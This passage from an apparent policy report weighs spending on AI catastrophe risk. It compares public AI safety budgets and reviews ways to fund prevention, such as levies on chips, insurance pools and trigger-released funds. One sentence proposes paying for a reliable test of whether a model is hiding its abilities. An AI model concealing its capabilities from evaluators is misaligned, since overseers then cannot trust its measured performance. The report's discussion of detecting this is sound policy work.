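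Taken separately, the $10 billion for AI is worth spending under the cautious values if it prevents a global catastrophe in one decade out of about 65,000. If the median sceptic's 0.1 percent risk were spread evenly until 2100, the risk in a decade would be about 0.013 percent. The spending would have to remove roughly an eighth of that, which a sceptic could reasonably doubt it would do. For someone who thinks the risk in a decade is 1 percent, it would have to remove only about one part in 650.

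Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that a society facing several possible catastrophes shouldn't necessarily prevent every one that would be worth preventing by itself, because each large programme leaves people poorer and changes what the next one is worth to them. This matters a great deal for Jones's figure, since five programmes at 15.8 percent of GDP would take 79 percent. It matters much less for Shulman and Thornley's programme, which costs little more than a tenth of 1 percent of GDP a year.

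### What governments spend on AI safety

Public budgets are small even by Shulman and Thornley's standard. Britain's AI Security Institute has had about £66 million a year, far more than its counterparts elsewhere. Congress allowed the American institute up to $10 million for 2024, and Canada promised its institute C$50 million over five years. Together, these budgets are roughly a tenth of the $1 billion a year that Shulman and Thornley would allow the United States alone to spend on AI risk.

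Research funding is also modest. Britain launched a £15 million fund in 2025 for research on making AI systems do what people intend, and the US National Science Foundation had earlier offered $20 million in safety grants. AI companies probably spend much more, but they don't publish comparable figures, and some of their safety work also improves their products. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications concern safety.

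All these figures predate the Hugging Face break-in. The clearest new commitments since July 2026 have been private, with OpenAI moving staff to safety work and six companies agreeing to hire auditors. The three main proposals in Congress would require public money for a new regulator, but none had passed by early December. Governments usually set budgets a year at a time, so any large increase in public funding from the break-in would probably first appear in 2027.

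### Ways to pay before a disaster

Governments already have several ways to pay for prevention that don't depend on public alarm. These methods differ in when the money becomes available and whether they can deal with gradual harm, such as damage to a society's shared knowledge.

| Method | When money is available | Use against harm with no clear event |
|---|---|---|
| Standing fund | At any time | Good |
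| Levy on developers | Continuously | Good |
| Advance purchase commitment | When someone delivers a product that works | Limited |
| Insurance | After a loss that the policy covers | Poor |
| Liability | After a settlement or judgment | Poor |
| Release by a trigger | When a written condition is met | Possible, with a good measurement |

A standing fund saves time in an emergency. In January 2020, US health officials could draw on a $105 million reserve for the new coronavirus, about six weeks before Congress passed its first emergency funding. A standing fund can also pay for work that no single event would prompt, such as yearly tests of how well people judge evidence. But a legislature can take the money for other purposes. In 2010 Congress created a disease prevention fund, with $15 billion planned over ten years, and in 2012 it took $6.25 billion from the fund's future budget to help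 cover doctors' fees.

Prevention is harder to neglect when a levy funds it every year. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, Congress began charging oil companies five cents a barrel for a fund that pays for cleaning up spills. Jones ends his paper by asking whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research. If developers bought $400 billion of chips a year, a 1 percent tax would raise $4 billion. Governments could collect the tax without proving which model had made the public worse at checking facts. The main danger is that a regulator that depends on the levy may come to want the industry to grow.

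With an advance purchase commitment, a government promises to buy something that doesn't exist yet. In 2009 five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion toward buying pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries, and companies expanded production in response. A government could also promise to buy a reliable way of telling whether a model is hiding its abilities. But the buyer has to define success precisely, which is hard for a goal like a better-informed public.

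Insurance and liability make developers pay for the danger they create, and an insurer can demand inspections before it sells a policy. American nuclear operators must each carry $500 million of cover and contribute to a shared pool if an accident costs more, which brings the total to about $16 billion. Each operator therefore has a financial reason to care how the others run their plants. AI companies could form a similar pool, but it would run out long before it covered a global catastrophe, so Tan wants developers to pay deposits in advance. Neither insurance nor liability suits gradual harm, since a voter slightly misled by a chatbot can't show an insurer or a court what the harm cost.

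Money released by a trigger can arrive quickly if the trigger condition is well chosen. In 2017 the World Bank sold $320 million of bonds whose buyers would lose money in a pandemic, and the money they lost would go to poor countries. An Ebola outbreak that began in Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,200 people, but the bonds paid nothing because too few people had died in a second country. They paid out for COVID-19 only in April 2020, after the virus had reached most of the world.

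Drought insurance shows how a trigger could work for a slow harm. African Risk Capacity, an African Union agency, pays governments when satellite rainfall data and a crop model indicate a bad harvest, so nobody has to decide when the drought began. In 2016 the model initially indicated no payment for Malawi, although millions of people there needed food. It was set up for a slower-growing kind of maize than farmers had planted. The agency corrected the error and paid about $8 million. A fund that released money when people's unaided ability to check facts fell would also need a right of appeal, because its test might be measuring the wrong thing.
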